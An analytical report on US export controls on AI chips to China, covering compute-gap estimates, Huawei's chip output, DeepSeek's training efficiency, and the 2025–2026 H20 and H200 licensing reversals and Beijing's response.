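Strict American enforcement reduces Chinese firms' compute by 13 or 14 percent of the American total, whether Chinese chipmaking stays weak or grows strongly. If it stays weak, enforcement raises the gap from 5x to 17x, which means that Chinese compute falls from 20 to 6 percent of the American total. If it grows strongly, the gap rises from 3x to 5x, and Chinese compute falls from 33 to 20 percent. Enforcement looks much more important in the weak case mostly because the gap is expressed as a ratio. Strong domestic growth adds about the same amount of compute under either policy, assuming that the American total does not change.

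Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two policies is most likely, because the White House worries about Chinese retaliation and its technology advisers keep gaining and losing influence. It also argues that the US would need to close off smuggling and unregulated rental before either policy could work. If the US wants to sell access, it will have little to sell while buyers can get the same chips elsewhere.

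### How much Huawei can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million much faster ones. About 430,000 of Huawei's chips are 910Cs, its best model of 2025, at roughly 0.76 H100 equivalents (H100e) each. The rest are from the new 950 series, at about half an H100e each. Huawei's total is about 880,000 H100e, just under 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. The share reaches 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

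Huawei's new 950 chip is slower than its older 910C by this measure, probably because of manufacturing yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Many of the 910C's processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) reportedly came from TSMC, while Huawei depends much more on SMIC for the 950. In a simple model, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. The 910C has two dies of about 6.65 square centimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 4. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26 percent of the larger dies would work and 45 percent of the smaller ones. Less mature factories have more defects, so they gain more from using small dies.

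Memory is an even tighter limit. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips (750,000 of the 950PR type) use slower memory instead of high-bandwidth memory. Another 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Only 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, mostly from ChangXin.

Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to grow quickly, cutting Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives a gap of about 100 times, so Huawei would still make only about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia if it used Chinese memory alone.

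Huawei is aiming for a sevenfold improvement over two generations of Ascend chips, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Little of that can come from denser circuits. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips, and SMIC's next process adds only about 20 percent. Huawei will instead use more silicon per chip and make the chips faster on low-precision numbers. It also plans to stack layers of circuits, but not in an Ascend chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to do so. Somala and Bye conclude that Huawei will probably stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

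### Testing the 4 percent estimate

The 4 percent figure predates Epoch AI's study. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire calculated that Huawei's output would equal 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic uses the same figures for 2026 and 2027 to argue that the compute gap is widening.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or 1 to 2 percent of the 6.89 million the US will make. A B300 is worth about 2.5 H100e, so Epoch AI's figure for Huawei equals about 350,000 B300s, more than twice the top of that range. The two organisations therefore disagree about how much Huawei will produce, as well as about whether to compare it with Nvidia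 or with the whole American industry.

A more optimistic case for Huawei starts from SMIC's factories. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, which it calls a conservative estimate. If all of that capacity went to Ascend chips, SMIC could produce tens of millions of dies a year. At two dies per chip, 20 million dies would make 10 million 950-type chips, or 5 million H100e, about 22 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output.

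That figure is a ceiling, because the dies are useless without memory and SMIC also has to make phone chips and fill other customers' orders. But it shows that Huawei's output could rise several times over if the memory shortage eased, a possibility that the estimates based on current production can miss. For 2026, about 4 percent still looks like the best estimate, with 6 percent more plausible than 20.

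Comparing raw speed also makes Huawei look weaker than it is for some uses. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing speed per dollar as the 950DT, Huawei's version with high-bandwidth memory, but about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei also connects hundreds of chips into one system to make up for each chip's weakness. But its software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably achieve a smaller share of their theoretical speed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that demand has still pushed up the price of the 950PR by about 20 percent.

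The 4 percent figure covers one year's production by two companies, so it is consistent with a national gap of about 7 to 1. China's total includes years of imports, smuggled chips and rentals. The difference between the two figures reflects how much China still depends on American chips.

### Whether electricity can make up the difference

China generates far more power than the US. *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) puts China's installed capacity at about 3,400 gigawatts, two and a half times the American total, and cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the US will be 47 gigawatts short by 2028. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a power buildout that could help China narrow the AI gap with the US. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as the leader in energy but the G7 countries and their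 partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing.

An American power shortage of 47 gigawatts would be serious. The 5.9 million chips that Nvidia is making in 2026 need about 12 gigawatts, at roughly 2 kilowatts each including servers and cooling, so the shortage would equal the power needed for nearly four years of production at that rate. American companies can ease the problem by building data centers abroad, and newer chips do more with the same power. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of its predecessor, Blackwell.

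China's spare power is less useful without good chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. The site has capacity for 286 megawatts, but they put the chips running there at only 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much compute.

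### Why a tenfold shortfall means a lag of months

If one side has close to ten times the compute, it seems odd that its models are only months ahead. Part of the answer is that compute grows exponentially. Suppose the leader has R times as much as the follower and both totals grow by a factor of g each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, when g^t = R. Therefore:

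t = ln(R) / ln(g)

Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. With R = 10 as a round number, that gives a lag of 2.5 years, or 30 months. The formula should use effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms that get more out of each chip. If those improvements tripled the effective compute from each chip every year, which is only an assumption, g would be 7.5 and the lag would be 14 months. For the lag to be seven months, effective compute would have to grow about 52-fold a year.

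Azhar and Petrovic visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics labs and wrote an essay, which Huxiu republished in Chinese as *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026). They calculated that with one-eighth of America's compute, China should be more than two years behind, but they estimated the lag at six to eight months. They concluded that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much out of each unit of compute as expected.

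The formula gives a similar answer. Growth of 2.5 times a year comes to a factor of 1.7 over seven months. An eightfold gap in chips is therefore having the effect of a 1.7-fold gap, which leaves a factor of 4.7 unexplained. Efficiency is only one possible explanation for that remainder.

Chinese labs have become more efficient. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, for example, cuts by 93 percent the memory a model uses to keep track of a text, and the rest of the Chinese industry adopted it within a year. But this explanation is weakened by the fact that DeepSeek published the method, so American labs can use it too. Azhar and Petrovic reply that American labs have less reason to economise because they have plenty of chips. Chinese labs may also have saved effort by training on American models' outputs. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that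 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of this, while analysts said it was not the only explanation.

The formula also treats a country's compute as if all of it went into one model, but a single training run needs only a small part of the total. The run described earlier, with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, would take a little over four days on Horinger's 81,000 H100e at 40 percent of peak speed. A run ten times larger would take six weeks. China has enough chips for runs of that size, but fewer left over for experiments and customers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would soon match American ones, but that America's larger stock of chips would still give it an advantage in transforming its economy.

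Developers trained today's models on chips they could use months ago, so a recent change in the compute gap will not yet have affected the lag. Ahmed cites export controls as one reason Chinese models may fall further behind. Anthropic expects the leader's advantage in experiments to build up over time, and Parrack argues that it will grow even stronger once more chips also mean more AI researchers. The formula leaves out this growing advantage because it assumes that both sides' algorithms improve at the same rate.

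If the formula is roughly right about growth, tighter controls bring diminishing returns. Each doubling of the compute gap adds the same amount to the lag, ln(2)/ln(g) years, where g is the annual growth factor. In Rhodium Group's projection for 2027, strict enforcement doubles the gap. That would add nine months to the lag if g is 2.5, four months if it is 7.5, and only two months at the 52-fold growth needed to explain a seven-month lag. Anthropic's goal of a 12-to-24-month lead would then require far more than doubling the gap, unless the US also stopped Chinese developers from learning from American models or American research began to speed up.

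## DeepSeek under the first chip controls, 2022 to January 2025

Between October 2022 and January 2025, the US tightened its controls on AI chips for China in four rounds. Over the same period DeepSeek, founded in 2023 by the hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng, built models that came close to the best American ones. Some people concluded that the controls had failed, and others that they needed to be stricter.

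### The four rounds of rules

Before October 2022, US controls on chips for China depended mostly on the buyer and the intended use. China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made both hard to establish, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The new rule therefore restricted chips by their performance. Exporters needed a licence for any chip that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing speed. Most applications faced a presumption of denial. The rule also restricted advanced chipmaking tools to keep Chinese companies from making such chips themselves.

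A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had learned that some chips below the 2022 limits could train AI models almost as well as the restricted ones. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap. It dropped the test of connection speed, as the National Law Review noted, so computing speed alone could trigger a licence requirement. It also limited performance density, which is computing speed divided by the area of the chip, because a buyer could otherwise have matched one restricted chip with several small ones. Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, so BIS extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries. BIS knew that Chinese companies were also using data centres abroad, but it only asked for comments on that.

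The third round, in December 2024, targeted China's own AI chips. BIS restricted sales of foreign high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese designers had still been able to buy, and of 24 more types of chipmaking equipment. It also added 140 companies to the Entity List.

BIS issued two more rules in January 2025. The first required contract chipmakers to presume that any advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless a trusted designer or packaging company vouched for it. BIS issued it after processor dies that TSMC had made for another customer turned up in a Huawei product. The second, the AI diffusion rule, was meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. It required licences almost worldwide, exempted 18 close allies and capped most other countries at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s each through 2027, with exceptions for approved companies. The Trump administration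 dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, days before companies had to start complying.

### Why the H800 was legal and then was not

The 2023 rule defines total processing performance (TPP) as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its score is the highest result. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

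Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The H800, which Nvidia made for China, differs from the H100 only in the speed of its links to other chips and in 64-bit arithmetic, according to Lenovo Press. Its 8-bit speed, and therefore its TPP, is the same, and AI training hardly uses 64-bit arithmetic. The H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, so its TPP is 2,368.

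| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence needed under the 2022 rule | Licence needed under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The H800 had more than three times the permitted TPP, but the 2022 rule applied only to chips that exceeded the limits on both TPP and link speed. The link limit was 600 gigabytes a second, and the H800's links ran at 400 according to Lenovo, or 300 according to TechPowerUp (2023). BIS had assumed that slow links would make a chip poor for training, since thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. When BIS dropped the link test, the H800's TPP was enough to require a licence. By then, Nvidia had been able to sell the chip without one for about seven months.

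The H20 also avoided the 2023 rule's lower limits. A data-centre chip needed a licence at a TPP of 2,400 if its performance density was at least 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 if its density was at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just under the first limit, and its 814-square-millimetre die gives it a density of 2.9, which is under the second. SemiAnalysis described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line". Nvidia could also restore the H100's full link speed, because the rule no longer limited it. The faster links helped make the H20 good at running trained models. Its sale became a separate dispute after January 2025.

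### What V3 cost

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and described the training in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips. The main training run, on 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million chip-hours, or a little under two months. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours, and the final stage, which trains a model to follow instructions, took 5,000. Assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek calculated a total cost of $5.576 million.

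The reported chip-hours are plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per training token, so the main run, on 14.8 trillion tokens, needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, roughly a third of the H800's peak speed on 16-bit numbers and a sixth of its peak on 8-bit numbers, which developers commonly achieve. For comparison, Meta reported 30.8 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model of 2024, which V3 beat on most benchmarks.

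The $5.6 million covers one successful training run. DeepSeek said it excludes earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries, and it is based on an assumed rental price for the chips, which is far less than the price of buying them. DeepSeek also used an early R1 model to generate reasoning examples for V3's final training stage, and the total excludes the cost of developing that model.

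Many commentators nevertheless compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called this a false comparison in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He put the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. He also cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. If those reports were right, training V3 used about 4 percent of DeepSeek's chips.

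### How DeepSeek saved compute

The largest saving came from the mixture-of-experts architecture. Most of V3's parameters are in small sub-networks called experts, and the model routes each token to eight of the 256 experts in a layer. Using all 671 billion parameters for every token would have taken 18 times as much compute.

This only works well if the experts share the load, because otherwise the other chips have to wait for the ones that hold popular experts. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance during training, which makes the model slightly worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus, b. The model picks the experts with the highest s + b, where s is how well the expert suits the token. After each training step, DeepSeek lowered b for overloaded experts and raised it for idle ones. The bonus affects which experts the model picks but not how much weight their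 outputs get.

DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. An 8-bit format covers only a narrow range, so the program has to rescale values to fit, and rescaling to fit one very large value can push the others towards zero. To limit this, DeepSeek rescaled values in small groups, of 128 each for the data flowing through the model. It also found that the H800 was imprecise when adding up long series of 8-bit products, with errors of up to nearly 2 percent in one test. It therefore moved the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 terms. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result.

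Communication between chips was the other bottleneck. The experts were spread over many servers, and the chips needed about as much time to exchange data as to compute. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, sends the data for one batch while the chips work on another, so the exchange adds almost no delay. DeepSeek also sent each token to at most four servers and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication.

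### What R1 added

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 was V3 trained further to reason at length before answering, like OpenAI's o1, which had come out a few months earlier. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek published its training method and the model's weights.

The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The model writes a group of answers to the same mathematics or coding problem, and a program checks which are correct. Each answer then gets a score:

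A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where r is the answer's own reward. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Because the group supplies the standard of comparison, DeepSeek did not need a second large model to judge the answers.

In an experimental version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek used this method without first showing the model any worked examples of reasoning. Its score on a 2024 mathematics contest rose from 16 to 71 percent. R1, which DeepSeek also trained on some examples to make its reasoning readable, reached 80 percent, level with o1. DeepSeek later said this stage cost $294,000, on top of the cost of V3.

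Amodei thought R1 much less interesting than V3, because it essentially reproduced o1. A reader of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong forum post linking to his essay, objected that this left out R1-Zero, which the team behind the ARC-AGI puzzles considered more important than R1. The objection was fair, since R1-Zero showed other developers that rewards for correct answers could be enough to produce long reasoning. But Amodei explained well why a company with few chips could match o1. Reasoning training was so new, he argued, that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. He expected this to end once companies were spending hundreds of millions.

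### Did the controls fail?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. It also argued that overly broad controls cost American companies sales and did little for the American lead. If this is right, tightening the controls further could make matters worse.

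The controls probably explain part of DeepSeek's efficiency, but not most of it. Some of V3's engineering looks like a response to them. Developers often split each layer of a model across several chips, which requires very fast links within a server. DeepSeek avoided this during training, and its engineers later attributed the choice to the H800's reduced link speed. But the delay that DualPipe hides arose mainly between servers, where DeepSeek's network was about as fast as that of a typical H100 cluster, and mixture of experts and 8-bit arithmetic save money on any chip.

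V3's cost was also roughly in line with the industry's progress. Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came out up to a year after Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and he judged it worse by the equivalent of a factor of two in compute. Together, these estimates imply that V3 should have cost about one-eighth as much as Sonnet. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) uses a slower trend, in which the compute needed halves every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. With the same quality adjustment, V3 would be about 5.7 times cheaper than Sonnet. If Sonnet cost $40 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, V3 would have cost $5 million on Amodei's trend and $7 million on RAND's. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million. Amodei has an interest in playing down a competitor, and nobody outside Anthropic can check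 what Sonnet cost, but RAND's trend leads to much the same conclusion.

Amodei's second argument was that efficiency multiplies the value of chips and does not replace them. If a new method doubles what each chip can do, a company with ten times as many chips gains ten times as much from it. If the leader has 100,000 chips and the follower has 10,000, a doubling in efficiency that only the follower knows how to achieve cuts the leader's effective advantage from tenfold to fivefold. Once the leader adopts the same method, its advantage is tenfold again. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could adopt them quickly. Amodei expected them to spend the savings on smarter models instead of buying fewer chips.

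He also denied that V3 showed the controls were useless, because DeepSeek had probably bought its H800s before October 2023. The H20s in its reported stock were legal, and any H100s must have been smuggled, though Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied with the controls. The timing argument is a fair defence of the 2023 rule, which could not remove chips already in China, but it is also an admission that the 2022 rule failed to keep DeepSeek from getting chips good enough to train a near-frontier model.

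Liang, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that his main constraint was the embargo on advanced chips and that money had never been the problem. He estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their training methods and their use of data were each half as efficient. His estimate weakens the claim that scarcity had already made Chinese labs more efficient, at least before V3.

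Liang's complaint also seems to conflict with Amodei's account. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was not substantially shorter of chips than American companies and that the controls were not the main reason it innovated. The two views are easier to reconcile if Liang was thinking about the next models. Amodei estimated that the large American companies had only two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek in early 2025, but he expected that gap to grow greatly with the next generation of data centres.

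Amodei's forecast about smuggling has held up less well. He doubted that anyone could easily smuggle a million chips and thought well-enforced controls could keep China from getting millions. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, more than half of it smuggled or rented abroad. No single Chinese company has close to that many, and enforcement was weaker than Amodei wanted, so this is stronger evidence against the controls as the US applied them than against controls in general.

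### DeepSeek after R1

DeepSeek's later models fit the view that chips still matter. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia's after failing to complete a successful run. When it released V3.2 that December, DeepSeek conceded that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

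DeepSeek's lag grew from about one month for R1 to eight months for V4 Pro on Epoch AI's index. R1 came out when reasoning training was new and cheap, as Amodei pointed out, so one month was probably never DeepSeek's normal lag. But Kimi K3, which Moonshot built under the same controls, was only about three months behind at its release, by a different index. The increase in DeepSeek's lag may therefore be due as much to factors specific to the company as to American policy.

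### Two arguments in Washington

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent and President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. Within days, the leaders of the House committee on China urged the White House to consider restricting Nvidia's H20 chip. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* argued that the controls mattered more than ever, because AI might surpass human abilities between 2025 and 2027. RAND wanted smarter controls that would close the gaps DeepSeek had used.

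Others used the same near-match to argue against regulating AI in the United States. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that R1 proved Trump was right to repeal President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Sacks said that Biden's order had held American companies back, and that Biden had not asked whether China would restrict its own. In March, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking, and asked for relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures.

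Both positions predate R1. Amodei had called for stronger chip controls a few weeks before it came out, and Trump repealed Biden's AI order on the day of its release, a week before the stock market fell. R1's near-match with American models gave both camps a new argument, but it supports stronger chip controls much better than it supports rejecting safety rules. Rhodium Group projects that strict enforcement of the chip controls would double the compute gap in 2027. Scott Alexander estimated that concrete safety rules would reduce the American compute advantage by only 1 or 2 percent, so even a narrow lead is a weak reason to reject them.

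## Selling H20 and H200 chips to China, 2025 to 2026

Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until April 2025. Over the next 20 months, the US stopped sales of the H20, allowed them again, and then approved the H200, which is almost seven times as fast. Beijing discouraged or blocked purchases for most of that time, and few of the chips reached Chinese companies.

### The American reversals

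In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments. In July, the government promised to grant licences. In August, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*. In remarks to investors that month, summarised by VectorShift, Nvidia said that officials expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it.

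Nvidia thought it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if political problems eased. It had sold only about $50 million worth under the licences by its November report, according to Game Industry Library (2025). The government's 15 percent share of those sales would have been about $7.5 million.

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore about 15,800, more than six times the level at which a data-centre chip can need a licence.

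The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review if the exporter met these conditions:

- The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau are no more than half of those to American customers.
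- The sales do not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them.
- The buyer screens its customers and keeps unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests samples before export.

The performance limits are just high enough to include AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900, but they exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000. The easier review applies only to exports from the US to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wanted an eligible chip for its own data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial.

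Chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for laboratory testing, which lets the government collect its 25 percent from Nvidia as an import tariff. Using an import tariff also avoids a legal problem, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In its August quarterly report, Nvidia (2026) said it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers.

### Beijing's response

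On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Washington promised the H20 licences, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia. It asked whether anyone could track the H20 or shut it down remotely, and cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches. The regulator had some grounds for concern, since the Chip Security Act, then before Congress, would require exported AI chips to include location verification. But its questions also gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei.

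In August, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that they were reacting partly to Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, saying he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. In September, according to the same newspaper, the regulator told large companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China, and in October customs officers stepped up checks for Nvidia chips at major ports. Reuters reported in November that Beijing had barred foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres, which guaranteed Huawei and its domestic rivals some of the market.

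Beijing treated the H200 the same way at first. Reuters reported in January 2026 that customs officers had orders not to let it in. That month, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cited David Sacks's remark that China was "rejecting" the chip.

### Licensed, ordered and delivered

At the end of 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that the US had licensed more buyers by July 2026, but deliveries were still negligible. Nvidia said the Chinese government had restricted the sales, and it took a $0.4 billion charge for H200s it no longer expected to sell. Its shipments to China in the quarter to July 26 were less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion.

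Beijing then began to approve some imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August. Each company had an American licence for up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, that meant Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them.

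| Period | American policy | Chinese policy | Nvidia's licensed sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to July 2025 | H20 stopped | None needed | None |
| August to October 2025 | H20 licensed, 15 percent share expected | Advice not to buy, port checks | About $50 million |
| May to July 2026 | H200 licensed, 25 percent tariff | Imports restricted | Under $0.9 billion |
| August to October 2026 | Same | Some imports approved | $2.4 billion |
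| From mid-November 2026 | Same | Not tested | Shipments ended |

Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports the $2.4 billion figure from Nvidia's November 17 earnings call. On the same call, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these chips to China. It forecast $130 billion of revenue for the following quarter, with no data-centre computing sales to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The decision came days after Huang resigned as chief executive in a scandal over a customer suspected of diverting chips to China. He has since returned to the role.

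### The position in December 2026

The January rule still stands, so the US can license H200 sales case by case, but Nvidia is making no such sales. Congress is moving to restrict faster chips. In July, lawmakers set out to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) called this a new escalation in the technology rivalry.

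On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills to the defence bill, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The ban would not cover the H200, which is a generation older. None of this is law yet, but Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on December 8 with three chip measures in it, and that the House could vote within days.

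Politicians in both parties support tighter controls. Senate Democrats pressed Trump on chip controls in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). At the December 3 hearing, Scott said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit (transcript in Hendrix, 2026). The White House has been more conditional. Its economic adviser Kevin Hassett said in late November that it would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Tao's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

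### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

Huang has argued for years that American companies should not concede the Chinese market. In his December testimony, Huang (2026) said the US is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave a similar reason for allowing the H200. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said in a press release that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The argument relies heavily on software, because developers who have written programs for Nvidia's chips would need time and money to move them to Huawei's. Rhodium Group describes the supporters of sales as betting that this dependence will give the US strategic leverage.

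There is good evidence that Chinese companies keep choosing Nvidia's chips when they have alternatives and have trouble without them, which suggests that they depend on Nvidia. They have smuggled in and rented Nvidia chips on a large scale, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after failing to train a model on Huawei's chips. When Beijing relaxed its import block, Chinese companies bought $2.4 billion worth of Nvidia chips in a quarter.

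For the chips to provide leverage, the Chinese government would also have to find refusing them too damaging, but it refused them for about a year. Huang estimated in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Even the heavy dependence implied by a 95 percent share did not stop Beijing from turning the H20 away.

China's investment in its own chips rose whether American policy was open or strict. If China were becoming dependent on American chips, that investment should have weakened while they were on sale. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and its second in 2019 with about 204 billion. It set up the third and largest, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), in May 2024, when Nvidia could sell H20s to China freely. SMIC told investors that its monthly capacity was about 10 percent higher in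 September 2026 than a year earlier, though that includes many simple chips unrelated to AI.

Investment might have grown even faster without American sales, so this does not prove that they have no effect. Some evidence supports Huang. Cambricon reported revenue of 2.9 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, more than 40 times as much as a year earlier, and the US stopped H20 sales in the middle of that period. But Cambricon started from a tiny base, and most of the orders probably predate the ban. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted by Tao, thinks a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the move to domestic chips. American sales since April 2025 have been too small and too often interrupted to settle the question.

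### Does selling chips give away what China lacks?

Opponents of the sales think Chinese developers mainly lack computing power. If Huawei had chips it could not sell, an imported H200 might simply replace one of them. But Huawei is short of memory and demand for its chips is strong, so it can probably sell everything it makes, and almost every H200 adds to China's compute in the short run. This is the strongest point against Huang's argument, because a ban cannot make Chinese factories produce much more when they already lack parts.

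Nvidia delivered few chips, however. At an assumed price of $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 90,000 H200s. Counting each as one H100-equivalent, they would add about 3 percent to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can use. If ByteDance and Tencent had received all 200,000 of their licensed chips, the American compute advantage would have shrunk from about 6.1:1 to 5.7:1.

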